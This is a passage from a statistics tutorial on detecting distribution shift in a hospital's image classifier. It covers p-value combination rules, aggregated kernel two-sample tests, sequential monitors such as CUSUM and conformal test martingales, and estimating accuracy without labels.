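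The Cauchy combination turns each p-value into a number that follows the Cauchy distribution when there is no shift, averages these numbers and converts the result back:

T = (1/K) Σ tan((0.5 − pᵢ)π), p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

The Cauchy rule works because the average of independent Cauchy variables has the same distribution as any one of them, as does the average of identical copies. The rule is therefore exact when the p-values are independent or identical. In between it is approximate, but usually accurate for small p-values when the test statistics are correlated normal variables. In the example, T = 17.0 and p = 0.019. For small p, however, the tangent is close to 1/(πp), so the rule behaves much like the harmonic mean without its factor, and some forms of dependence must raise its false-alarm rate above the cut-off.

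The table adds a second case, in which all five views have a p-value of 0.02.

| Rule | Valid for dependent views | 0.20, 0.35, 0.08, 0.60, 0.004 | Five values of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Always | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Twice the average | Always | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Geometric mean × 2.70 | Always | 0.29 | 0.054 |
| Harmonic mean × 3.56 | Always | 0.066 | 0.071 |
| Cauchy | Approximately, for small p | 0.019 | 0.02 |
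| Fisher | No | 0.013 | 0.00002 |

### One strong view or many weak ones

Bonferroni depends only on the smallest p-value, so it can detect a shift that strongly affects a single view, but supporting evidence from the other views doesn't change its result. Twice the average p-value depends on all the views, so it can miss a shift that affects only one. With five views, it is at most 0.05 only if the p-values add up to no more than 0.125, so a single p-value above 0.125 prevents an alarm even if the other four are zero. It therefore suits only views that would all respond to the same shift.

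Fisher's rule gains from both patterns, which makes it attractive when the tests are independent. In the second case, it treats five results of 0.02 as five separate pieces of evidence. If they are one piece of evidence measured five times, the correct p-value is 0.02, and Fisher's is about 800 times too small.

Vovk and Wang simulated groups of z-tests with different amounts of shared data. Bonferroni had high power when the tests were independent or overlapped moderately, while the arithmetic mean did well when they overlapped heavily. The geometric mean did well in most settings and the harmonic mean poorly in nearly all of them. However, every test had the same true effect, so the simulations provide little evidence about a monitor in which only one view shifts. Judging from the table, the geometric mean would be a poor choice there.

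*Admissible ways of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (2020) argues for rules that hold under any dependence because an analyst usually has only one set of p-values, which is too little to learn how they depend on each other. It also notes that Simes's rule, a popular refinement of Bonferroni, needs an adjustment to be valid under any dependence. A hospital is better placed than this analyst to learn the dependence, because it still has the images and records behind the p-values.

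### Shuffling the largest statistic

With the original data, the hospital can measure the effect of dependence between the views instead of guarding against the worst case. It computes a test statistic for each view, divides each statistic by its usual spread to make them comparable, and keeps the largest. It then runs an ordinary permutation test on this largest value, recomputing every view's statistic after each shuffle of the patients.

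A permutation test must keep each patient's brightness, age and encoding together when it shuffles the data, to preserve the relations between views. Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023) stress in *MMD-FUSE* that the test is valid for any statistic, so using the largest of five statistics is as valid as using one.

The permutation test gains more over Bonferroni the more closely the views are related. For five independent views, it in effect gives each a cut-off of 1.02%, compared with Bonferroni's 1%, so the gain is tiny. If the five views are copies, it gives each the full 5%. Related views, such as two encodings of the same image, fall somewhere in between. The drawbacks are that the hospital must recompute every statistic for every shuffle and use the same patients in all the tests.

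The views' statistics also need comparable scales if the test uses the largest one. If one view's statistic varies between 0 and 100 and another's between 0 and 1, the largest will nearly always come from the first view. The false-alarm rate stays correct, but the second view adds almost nothing to the test's power.

### Aggregated kernel tests

The same problem arises inside a single MMD test, because the hospital has to choose a kernel bandwidth. A narrow kernel detects fine local differences and a wide one detects broad differences. Choosing the best bandwidth on half the data, as with the learned kernels described earlier, leaves only the other half for the test. Aggregated tests use many kernels on all the data and calibrate the combination by shuffling.

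Schrab, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test*, introduced a test called MMDAgg, which raises an alarm if any of its kernels does so at an adjusted level. It works as follows:

1. Give each kernel a positive weight w, with the weights adding up to at most 1.
2. Use one set of shuffles to find the threshold for each kernel at level u × w, for a trial value of u.
3. Use a second set of shuffles to estimate how often at least one kernel would exceed its threshold without a shift.
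4. Search for the largest u that keeps this rate at or below 5%.
5. Raise an alarm if any kernel exceeds its threshold on the real data.

Because each kernel has its own threshold, differences in scale do not matter. With ten equally weighted kernels, a Bonferroni correction would test each at 0.5%. If the ten kernels nearly always agree, the search finds a larger u and each kernel gets a level close to 5%. Schrab and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate stays within the chosen limit at any sample size.

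MMD-FUSE merges the kernels into one statistic instead. For r kernels with equal weights it is

(1/λ) log [ (1/r) Σ exp(λ MMDₖ² / √Nₖ) ]

where Nₖ corrects for the scale of kernel k and λ controls how strongly the largest values dominate. This is a soft maximum. With a large λ it approaches the largest value, and with a small λ it approaches the average, so it can use evidence from several kernels at once. *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* (2025) explains the problem with a plain maximum: it grows as kernels are added, whether or not they are relevant. Shuffling keeps the false-alarm rate correct even so, because the maximum grows on the shuffled data too, but the higher threshold can reduce power. *Classical and quantum kernel fusion for two-sample testing* uses the MMD-FUSE statistic to combine kernels of very different kinds.

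Biggs and colleagues compared the tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, the old and new photographs from the previous section. MMD-FUSE detected the difference in 94% of trials, MMDAgg in 88% and the learned kernel in 74%. Much of the aggregated tests' advantage comes from not splitting the data. They used 2,021 images from each set, while the learned kernel used about half of them for training. A single kernel with the median bandwidth reached 68% on the full data, while a Gaussian kernel with an optimised bandwidth but half the images reached 32%. On large samples of galaxy photographs, however, the learned kernel had more power than either aggregated test. Both aggregated tests remain standard points of comparison, for example in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026).

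These methods for combining bandwidths also work for feature views, because a kernel on the view v(x) is also a kernel on x. The hospital could use one kernel for brightness, another for the encoding and a third for the outputs, and could put more weight on the view it trusts most. Biggs and colleagues also prove that the hospital can train an encoder on all the images, reference and deployment together, and then test the same images, as long as the training does not use which set each image came from. This is useful when a batch is too small to split. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, meets this condition, but the classifier in a classifier two-sample test does not, because it is trained to tell the two sets apart.

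Aggregation cannot detect a change that is absent from every view. The squared MMD of an average of kernels is the average of their squared MMDs. In the correlation example, a kernel on brightness and a kernel on contrast both have a true MMD of 0, so any weighted sum of them does too. Detecting the change requires at least one kernel that takes both features as input.

### What each uninformative view costs

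More views make it more likely that at least one reflects the shift, but those that don't raise the threshold for an alarm. Suppose a two-sided z-test at the 5% level on one view alone has 80% power to detect a shift. The hospital then adds views that carry no information about this shift and applies a Bonferroni correction. The table shows the informative view's remaining power and the sample size needed to restore it to 80%.

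| Views tested | Power | Sample size for 80% power, relative to one view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 71% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 59% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 50% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 25% | 2.4 |

Adding the first useless view lowers power by 9 percentage points, while adding the tenth lowers it by only about one. Testing 100 views instead of one takes less than two and a half times as much data. A hospital with large batches can therefore test many views, but one with batches of 100 images should choose a few.

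Theoretical bounds for aggregated tests show the same slow growth. In the bound that Schrab and colleagues prove for MMDAgg, a kernel with weight w adds ln(1/w) to a term that contains ln(1/α), where α is the false-alarm rate. At α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is 3.0. With equal weights, ln(1/w) is 2.3 for 10 kernels and 4.6 for 100, so going from 10 to 100 kernels raises the sum of the two logarithms by about 43%. For MMD-FUSE, the penalty is at most ln r for r kernels, and it is smaller if many of the kernels detect the shift.

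In practice the loss of power can be even smaller. Schrab and colleagues report none in experiments that aggregated up to 12,000 kernels. Kernels with neighbouring bandwidths give very similar results, so thousands of them may be equivalent to only a few separate tests. Views such as age, scanner model and predicted probability have much less in common, so the table is probably a better guide for them.

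### Finding which view moved

After an alarm, the hospital needs to know which views have shifted. The simplest approach is to flag the views with small p-values. Holm's method does this while keeping the probability of flagging any unshifted view to at most 5%. It compares the smallest of the five p-values with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. In the example, 0.004 is below 0.01 but 0.08 is above 0.0125, so the hospital can flag only the predicted probability.

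Separate tests can also point at the wrong feature. If a hospital's patients become older and blood pressure rises with age, the distributions of both will change, even though blood pressure still has the same relation to age. A conditional test asks a narrower question. For each feature j, its null hypothesis is

P_train(xⱼ | all other features) = P_use(xⱼ | all other features)

The null hypothesis is true for blood pressure, because the distribution of blood pressure at a given age has not changed, but it is false for age.

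Kulinski and colleagues base their preferred test on the score, the gradient of the log density with respect to the input. They fit a density model to each sample and average the squared difference between the two models' scores. The joint density factors as P(x) = P(xⱼ | others) P(others), and the second factor does not depend on xⱼ, so the j-th component of the gradient is the score of feature j's conditional distribution. A single gradient computation therefore gives a statistic for every feature. They calibrate the statistics by resampling from the pooled data, apply a Bonferroni correction to decide whether there is a shift, and then name the feature with the largest statistic as the shifted one.

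The last step is necessary because a broken relation between features changes the conditional distributions of the features on both sides. In the example of brightness and contrast, the two features have equal statistics, so it is impossible to tell from the data which one moved. A third feature can make this possible. Suppose three standard normal features have pairwise correlations of 0.8, and the first becomes independent of the other two. The expected squared score difference, summed over the two distributions, is 17.0 for the first feature and 4.7 for each of the others, which identifies the first as the one that no longer agrees with the majority.

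In simulations with 25 sensors, Kulinski and colleagues shuffled the readings of one sensor, which left that sensor's own distribution unchanged. They measured the difficulty of each case by the mutual information between the shuffled sensor and the others. At a value of 0.2, the score test detected the shuffling and identified the right sensor in 96% of cases, while separate KS tests succeeded in essentially none. At 0.01, the score test found only 13%. For two normally distributed features, those values correspond to correlations of about 0.57 and 0.14.

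Detection was much harder on real sensor data. Kulinski and colleagues used recordings of household energy use, gas sensor readings and counts of COVID-19 deaths, all of which change naturally over time. With the ordinary threshold, the score test raised an alarm every time, whether or not there was an attack. A threshold that allowed for natural change lowered the detection rate to 9% or less on all three datasets. A more flexible density model raised the rate to 63% for energy use, but with many false alarms. It hardly helped on the other two datasets.

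Conditional tests assume that some features have not shifted and that these are related to the feature that has. The density model must also fit well enough that its errors are not mistaken for shifts. Kulinski and colleagues further assume that the sensors do not influence each other, since a false reading that altered neighbouring readings could preserve the relations between them.

DF-Locate, the method in *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (2023), uses a classifier instead of density models. It repeatedly trains the classifier to separate the two samples and uses each feature's importance in the classifier to find the shifted features. The paper proves that choosing the most informative features is the same as finding the shifted ones, but only when the number of shifted features is known and they separate the two samples perfectly, which will rarely happen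 with shifts in a hospital.

### Sparse joint shift

None of these methods considers the labels. Yet the mix of patients and the rate of disease often change together. Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022), propose a model for this called sparse joint shift. It allows the label y and a small set I of at most m features to change in any way, while the remaining features keep their distribution given both:

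P_train(other features | x_I, y) = P_use(other features | x_I, y)

Label shift is the special case in which I is empty. Covariate shift is also a special case if it affects only a few features.

Suppose a blood marker is high in 70% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without, regardless of age. In the training data, 10% of patients over 70 have pneumonia, so 25% of them have a high marker. If the share with a high marker rises to 35%, the new rate of pneumonia in this group must be (0.35 − 0.20)/(0.70 − 0.20) = 30%. For younger patients, a fall from 23% to 21.5% means that the rate of pneumonia has fallen from 6% to 3%. This method applies the label shift calculation from the previous section within each age group. Ordinary label shift could not describe the change, because the relation between age and pneumonia has changed.

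The calculation depends on knowing that age is the feature that shifted. With only age and one marker, the marker might have changed instead, and there would be no third feature to distinguish the two explanations. Chen and colleagues prove that unlabelled data determine the answer if the features outside any two candidate sets still distinguish the classes, meaning that their distributions for the different classes are linearly independent. This condition fails if two candidate sets can together cover all the features, so the shift must be confined to a minority of features. It also fails if the remaining features carry no information about the disease. The example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, in which covariate shift and label shift look identical, has only one feature, so it cannot meet the condition.

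Chen and colleagues find the shifted features by searching for weights that make the labelled training data resemble the unlabelled deployment data. Each weight is an estimated density ratio that depends only on the label and at most m features. When all features take a limited number of values, they fit the weights by linear regression for every set of m features and keep the set that gives the closest match. For continuous features, they add a penalty that favours weights that depend on few features.

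Unlike a conditional test, sparse joint shift needs labelled training data, and its central assumption is stronger. That assumption is plausible for patient records in which age, region or referral practice changes. It fails if the features are pixels and a new scanner alters all of them, but it may hold for a short list of summary features if the scanner affects only one or two. Unlabelled data can partly check the model. If no sparse set of weights reproduces the deployment data, the model is wrong, but a good match does not prove it right, because P(y|x) can change without affecting the distribution of the inputs.

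## Tests that run continuously on a stream

The tests described so far compare one deployment batch with the reference set and then stop. A hospital receives new images every day and wants to learn of a shift soon after it begins. It could run a batch test every week, but each test brings another chance of a false alarm. With 52 independent weekly tests at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year without any shift is

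1 − 0.95⁵² = 0.93

Tests that share a reference set are not fully independent, which changes this figure somewhat but leaves the expected number of false alarms at 2.6 a year.

A Bonferroni correction for 52 tests lowers the cut-off to 0.00096, which is below the smallest p-value a permutation test with 999 shuffles can give. Using more shuffles fixes this, but the correction still reduces the tests' power, and the hospital has to decide in advance how many tests it will run. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) tries an open-ended schedule in which the cut-off for the i-th test is proportional to 1/i². If all the cut-offs add up to 5%, the cut-off for the hundredth test is 0.000003.

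### Control charts

Factories have long used control charts to monitor production, and the same charts work for a feature view with one number per image. Suppose this number follows a standard normal distribution, N(0,1), before the shift and N(0.5,1) after it. The logarithm of the density ratio for a value x is then 0.5x − 0.125. The cumulative sum chart (CUSUM) adds up these logarithms and never lets the total fall below zero:

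Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + 0.5xₙ − 0.125)

The test raises an alarm when the running sum C reaches a threshold h. Each new value lowers the sum by 0.125 on average before the shift and raises it by 0.125 on average afterwards. The sum cannot fall below zero, so a long period without a shift does not delay the detection of a later one.

A higher threshold h makes false alarms rarer and detection slower. The average time to a false alarm, or average run length, is at least eʰ observations, while the delay after a shift is roughly h/0.125. For an average run length of 1,000, h is 6.9 and the delay is about 55 observations. Each tenfold increase in the run length adds only about 18 observations to the delay, but this performance depends on knowing the distributions before and after the shift. *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) argues that the distribution after the change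 is usually unknown in practice.

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) needs no such model. Its update rule is

zₙ = λxₙ + (1 − λ)zₙ₋₁

With λ = 0.1, the newest value has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, the next 8.1%, and so on. A small λ smooths out noise and suits small, lasting shifts.

*EWMA model based shift-detection methods for detecting covariate shifts in non-stationary environments* (Raza, Prasad and Li, 2014) uses this average to predict the next value. Its detector raises a provisional alarm when xₙ falls outside zₙ₋₁ ± Lσ, where σ is the size of recent prediction errors and L sets the width of the limits. A single odd value can trigger this alarm, so a second stage waits for more data and runs a KS test on the values before and after the suspected shift.

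In one simulation of 2,000 values, the mean jumped from 1 to 3 halfway through. The first stage detected the jump immediately, with false alarms on 0.05% of values. At that rate, a hospital with 250 images a week would get a false alarm every eight weeks. The second stage removed the false alarms but delayed detection by 10 values, compared with 60 for a competing method. In a second simulation with nine jumps, the second stage again removed all false alarms but missed one jump.

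Raza and colleagues also built a chart that monitors several features at once and accounts for the correlations between them. It did much worse on real data. On five channels of brain recordings, it had a false-alarm rate of 45% and missed 62% of the shifts. Separating the channels into independent components and adding the second stage reduced the false-alarm rate to 28% and the share of missed shifts to 18%.

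### Test martingales

A chart with a finite average run length will eventually raise a false alarm, but a test martingale can limit the probability of ever raising one. It can be thought of as the wealth of a bettor who starts with 1 and bets on each new image that a shift has occurred. If nothing has shifted, the bets are fair, so the expected wealth after the next image equals the current wealth, whatever has happened so far. A process with this property is called a martingale.

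To detect a shift from N(0,1) to N(0.5,1), the bettor can multiply the wealth by the density ratio, exp(0.5x − 0.125), after each observation x. An observation of 1 multiplies the wealth by 1.45, and an observation of −1 multiplies it by 0.54. Without a shift, the average factor is exactly 1.

Now let the bettor stop on reaching 20. Fair bets cannot raise the expected wealth above 1. If the probability of reaching 20 were greater than 1/20, the expected wealth at that point would exceed 1, which is impossible. This argument gives Ville's inequality:

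P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

Sounding an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 5%, no matter how often or how long the hospital checks.

After the shift, the logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.125 per observation on average. At that rate, the wealth reaches 20 after about ln 20/0.125 = 24 observations, though single runs vary widely. A one-sided z-test planned for exactly 25 observations would detect the same shift with 80% power, while the bettor reaches 20 within 25 observations in only about 60% of runs. The bettor has less power at that point because its test allows a check after every image, but unlike the z-test, it can continue after observation 25.

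These figures assume a bet on the right alternative. If the mean rises by only 0.25, the same bet's average growth is zero, and if the mean falls, the bettor loses money. A safer strategy divides the initial wealth among bets on several possible shifts. The total is still a martingale, and the most successful bet soon accounts for most of it.

### Averaging the wealth of several views

The hospital can combine feature views in the same way, by giving each view its own bettor and averaging their wealth. If only one of five views has shifted, the other four bettors add little to the average, so the wealth of the bettor on the shifted view must reach about 100 to bring the average to 20. This takes ln 100/0.125 = 37 observations instead of 24. If all five views shift and their bettors do equally well, the average reaches 20 as quickly as a single bettor's wealth would.

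The views may depend on each other in any way, but the wealth processes for all five must be martingales with respect to the same history. Each bet has to be fair given everything the hospital has seen in all the views, not just the past of its own view. Delayed records can break this condition. Suppose two views reflect the same fair coin toss, but the second view arrives a day late. Two bettors each start with wealth 1, and the first stakes everything on heads while the second stakes everything on tails. Their average wealth after the first day is 1.5 if the coin landed heads and 0.5 if it landed tails, and after the second day it is 1 either way. If the hospital stops when the average reaches 1.5 and otherwise waits for the second day, the expected average is 1.25, which is more than the starting value of 1. The argument behind Ville's inequality therefore no longer applies to the average,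 even though each bettor's wealth is a martingale given its own past.

Without a common history, the hospital can raise an alarm when any one of the five reaches 100. Each has a lifetime false-alarm rate of at most 1%, so their combined rate is at most 5%. In the example with one shifted view, this also takes about 37 observations, so averaging is faster only when several views provide evidence.

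Separate bettors also help diagnose the cause of a shift. Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, monitored a simulated aircraft that used a camera to follow the runway centreline. One martingale used the camera images and the other used the system's outputs. A worn camera should change the images but not the distribution of steering errors, while a new airport should change both. For each view, a neural network classified data as old or new. A correct guess multiplied the wealth by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54, and the alarm threshold was 100.

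The correct alarm went off after an average of 15 steps for camera noise and 22 for a new airport. Reaching 100 takes at least 13 guesses, even if all are correct, so the network must have been right nearly every time on the noisy images. An older martingale method took 38 steps for the noise and 63 for the new airport. Neither method raised a false alarm in the 200-step runs without a shift. The diagnosis depends on knowing which views a fault will affect, and a scanner fault that also changes a classifier's outputs would be mistaken for a new airport.

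### Conformal test martingales

In the example with two normal distributions, the bettor knew the distribution before the shift. A conformal test martingale does not need to know it. Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, construct one as follows:

1. Give each observation a score, such as its distance from the nearest training example or the classifier's error on it.
2. Rank the newest score among all the scores so far. The p-value is the share of scores below it, with ties broken at random.
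3. Bet on the p-value by multiplying the wealth by 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1.
4. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches the threshold.

If the observations are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The bets are then fair whatever the distribution of the data. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.45. The bettor divides the initial wealth equally among the three values of ε and afterwards moves little of it between them.

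Vovk and colleagues tested this by training models to predict the quality of white wines and then switching the stream to red. With a threshold of 100, a score based on the distance to the nearest training wine, which uses only the inputs, raised an alarm after a median of 29 red wines. Scores based on a neural network's prediction errors took 55, and the absolute errors of a support vector regression took 720. The score acts as a feature view here, and a poor choice of score can delay the alarm far more than a poor betting strategy. The drawback of the distance score is that it would raise an alarm even if the model predicted red wines perfectly.

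A bettor loses money while nothing happens. In simulations without a shift, the median wealth after a million observations was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰, and a later shift would first have to make up this loss. The remedy is to compare the present wealth S with its past values, as CUSUM does:

γₙ = (Sₙ/Sₙ₋₁) × max(γₙ₋₁, 1)

The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure replaces CUSUM's max(γₙ₋₁, 1) with γₙ₋₁ + 1, so it sums over all possible starting points instead of choosing the best one. With a threshold of c, both procedures have an average run length of at least c, but neither limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. A false alarm can also come much earlier than the average. When Vovk and colleagues simulated the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure with a threshold of one million, a quarter of the false alarms came before observation 320,000.

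*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that these standard methods can be very slow to detect a shift. The plain martingale's delay can grow in proportion to the time before the shift, and the delay of the other two can grow with the square root of the required run length. The paper's method starts a new bettor at every past observation and again spreads the wealth over all the bets. By weighting the starting points, it can control either the lifetime false-alarm rate or the average run length.

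For late shifts and large run lengths, their best version has a delay of about

ln T/KL or ln(run length)/KL

where T is the time of the shift and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old. The second formula agrees with the CUSUM example, where the divergence is 0.125, although this method knows neither distribution. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also prove that no method can do better in this limit. In one simulation with a fixed score, restarting made detection up to about 350 times faster for the latest shifts. These results are recent, and the experiments behind that figure use simulated normal data rather than images.

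### Tolerating mild shifts

An ordinary conformal martingale treats any lasting change as evidence of a shift. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) proposes a weighted version that adapts to mild covariate shift and raises an alarm only if the adaptation fails. This version scores each observation by the model's prediction error, so it needs labels.

The method begins as an ordinary conformal martingale. A second martingale monitors the inputs alone, and when it grows large enough, the system starts to estimate the density ratio between new and old inputs. It then computes the p-value by weighting each reference score by the density ratio at its input. If patients become younger, errors on young reference patients count for more, and the errors typical of young patients stop looking unusual. The null hypothesis is now that P(y|x) has not changed and that the estimated density ratio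 is correct, so an alarm is evidence that at least one of these is false.

The second martingale, which uses only the inputs, helps tell these apart. If both raise an alarm, the likely cause is a covariate shift too large to correct by weighting, for example because the new patients are older than nearly everyone in the reference set. If only the first raises an alarm, concept shift is more likely, though the second may have failed to detect a change in the inputs.

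On photographs with altered brightness, the weighted martingale did not respond to slight corruption that set off the ordinary one. It responded to medium corruption without raising an alarm, and raised one when 70% of the images had the strongest corruption. On medical expenditure records, the prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time after the shift. The ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not.

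The 5% limit depends on the accuracy of the density ratio, and Prinster and colleagues leave the effect of approximate weights to future work. They also corrected their general theorem in a later version, which now requires each new observation to be independent of the order of the earlier ones, given their values. Covariate shift as they model it meets this condition, so the correction does not affect their experiments.

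### Tests that track the error rate

With labels, the hospital can also test directly for a rise in the error rate. Podkopaev and Ramdas compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate in the reference distribution, and a lower bound on the error rate in use that holds at all times simultaneously. Their test raises an alarm when

lower bound in use > upper bound in reference + tolerance

In simulations with 1,000 labelled reference examples, the upper bound was about 2.5 percentage points above the observed error rate. With an observed rate of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm goes off once the hospital can be confident that the error rate in use exceeds 17.5%. Shifts that do not change the error rate do not count as harmful, however large they are. On handwritten digits, the test consistently detected harm only when the images were displaced and distorted, although people would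 probably find blurred or scribbled-over digits harder to read.

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected delay of its test is inversely related to the size of the rise in error. The labels may take much longer to arrive than the test takes to use them. They must also come from a representative group of patients. If the hospital learns the diagnosis only for women it has recalled, it will not see the cancers the classifier missed.

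Prinster and colleagues compared their martingales with this error-rate test on three datasets with concept shift. At the same 1% lifetime false-alarm rate, the martingales needed 116 to 190 observations on average to detect the shift, and the error-rate test needed 537 to 803. When both methods controlled the average run length instead, the gap was small on two of the datasets. The methods also differ in what they detect, because a martingale can respond to a change in the pattern of errors that leaves the average error unchanged.

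### Independence, seasons and gradual change

Bets can be unfair even when the distribution has not changed, for example if the bettor treats dependent images as independent. Suppose all four images in a woman's mammography exam give the same value. Without a shift, the expected wealth of a bettor who treats them as independent grows by a factor of exp(1.5) ≈ 4.5 per woman. An alarm set at a wealth of 20 would then have a lifetime false-alarm rate of about one in three instead of 5%. The hospital should therefore make one bet per woman.

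Seasonal changes violate exchangeability too. If pneumonia is more common every winter, a conformal martingale can correctly detect that winter images differ from summer ones, even though the hospital expected this. Vovk and colleagues suggest shuffling new observations in batches before testing them. Shuffling each week's images would remove differences between weekdays but not between seasons, and it would delay the test by up to a week. A reference set that covers a whole year doesn't solve the problem either, since any single winter still differs from the year as a whole. The hospital could compare each winter with earlier winters, if it has enough of them.

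A monitor that adapts to its own data can miss gradual change. In the EWMA detector with λ = 0.05, a mean that rises by 0.01 standard deviations per image stays only 0.2 standard deviations above the moving average. After 250 images the mean has risen by 2.5 standard deviations, and the detector may not have raised an alarm. Conformal martingales have a similar weakness because new observations join the pool that later ones are ranked against. In some of the wine experiments, the wealth stopped growing once red wines had become common in the pool. The theory of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas covers only an abrupt change from one fixed distribution to another.

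Podkopaev and Ramdas allow the distribution to drift, using a confidence bound that requires independence but not a constant error rate. They test the average error rate since monitoring began, as does *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026). After a long good record, this average can be slow to show a recent rise in errors. If the error rate is 10% for the first 1,000 patients and 30% after that, the average does not pass 15% until after another 333 patients, even before allowing for statistical uncertainty. Starting a new test at every observation avoids this problem, but it replaces the lifetime limit on false alarms with an average run length of at least 1/δ, where δ is the false-alarm rate of each test. At δ = 5%, that guarantees an average of only 20 observations before a false alarm, so each test needs a much smaller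 δ.

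## What unlabelled data can reveal about accuracy

Tests on the error rate need labels, which arrive late. Until then, the hospital can estimate its classifier's accuracy from the unlabelled deployment images only by assuming something about the shift. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate can be wrong too.

### Two worlds with the same images

Suppose a classifier predicts "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for every image in a deployment batch, and all its predictions are correct. If every true label were reversed but the images stayed the same, all its predictions would be wrong. P(x) is identical in the two cases, so no test on the images can distinguish them, whichever view it uses. Any estimate of accuracy computed from the images also has the same distribution in both. An estimate â has an error of 1 − â in the first case and â in the second. These errors add up to 1, so the estimate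 is off by at least 50 percentage points in one of the cases, however many images the hospital collects.

Ordinary shifts cause the same problem as the far-fetched second world. The earlier classifier flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without. Suppose that an image carries no information beyond whether the classifier flags it. When 10% of patients have pneumonia, the classifier flags 17% of all patients and is right 89% of the time. If the flagged share then rises to 45%, the unlabelled data are the same under label shift and covariate shift, but the accuracy differs. Under label shift, half the patients now have pneumonia, and the accuracy is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 85%. Under covariate shift, a flagged patient still has a 47% chance of having pneumonia and an unflagged patient a 98% chance of not having it, so the accuracy is 0.45 × 0.47 + 0.55 × 0.98 = 75%.

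Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, even if we know the training distribution and the new P(x) perfectly, we can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data only if our assumptions leave a single possible P(y|x). So no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

### What assuming covariate shift buys

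Covariate shift satisfies this condition, because P(y|x) is the same as in training. The hospital can then reweight its labelled reference images by the density ratio:

accuracy in use = average of w(x) × correct(x), w(x) = P_use(x) / P_train(x)

Here correct(x) is 1 if the classifier is right about a reference image and 0 otherwise. Suppose the classifier is right for 95% of patients under 70 and 80% of older patients, and the share of older patients rises from 20% to 50%. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for younger patients and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for older ones. The estimated accuracy falls from 92% to 87.5%.

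The calculation fails for inputs that could not occur in training, because the density ratio would require dividing by zero. If the hospital trained the classifier on adults and starts to X-ray children, reweighting the adult images cannot show how well the classifier does on children. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that P(y|x) can take any value at such inputs without affecting the training distribution. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) concludes that the size of a concept shift is not well defined for these inputs.

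The hospital can still put limits on the overall accuracy. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, split it into two parts:

accuracy = (1 − B) × accuracy on supported inputs + B × accuracy on the rest

where B is the share of inputs with too little training data. If 10% of patients are children and the accuracy on adults is 90%, the overall accuracy lies between 81% and 91%. Only labels for children can narrow this range.

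Pal and colleagues estimate the total probability of types missing from a sample with the Good-Turing formula, which divides the number of types that occur exactly once by the sample size. If 40 combinations of scanner, age group and body position each occur once among 2,000 training images, the next image has about a 2% chance of showing a new combination. The formula assumes that the next image comes from the same distribution, so it accounts for combinations that are missing because they are rare, but not for those that a shift introduces.

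Even without such gaps, the hospital has to estimate the density ratio. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that may decline to answer some inputs and has to guarantee both its error rate and the share of inputs it answers. The paper proves that no sample size is enough to certify both for every possible covariate shift if only an upper limit on the density ratio is known. Its practical method assumes that the shift changes only the proportions of groups fixed in advance. In a test on a question-answering system moved from the SQuAD question collection to NewsQA, the method refused to certify anything.

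### Three views that are independent given the label

Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, do not assume that P(y|x) stays the same. They assume instead that each input splits into three views that are independent given the label:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃ | y) = P(x₁|y) P(x₂|y) P(x₃|y)

Among patients with pneumonia, one view is assumed to carry no information about the other two, and the same is true among patients without it. This assumption applies only to the deployment data, so the training data may be completely different.

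The idea is easiest to see with two classes and one classifier per view. Let each classifier be equally accurate on both classes, with accuracies a₁, a₂ and a₃. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the first two agree at a rate of

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

If b = 2a − 1, so that b is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection, twice the agreement rate minus 1 equals b₁b₂. Suppose the classifiers agree on 74% of images (first and second), 66% (first and third) and 62% (second and third). Then

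b₁b₂ = 0.48, b₁b₃ = 0.32, b₂b₃ = 0.24

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives b₁² = 0.64, so b₁ = 0.8. Then b₂ = 0.6 and b₃ = 0.4. The hospital has therefore found the three accuracies, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, without using any labels.

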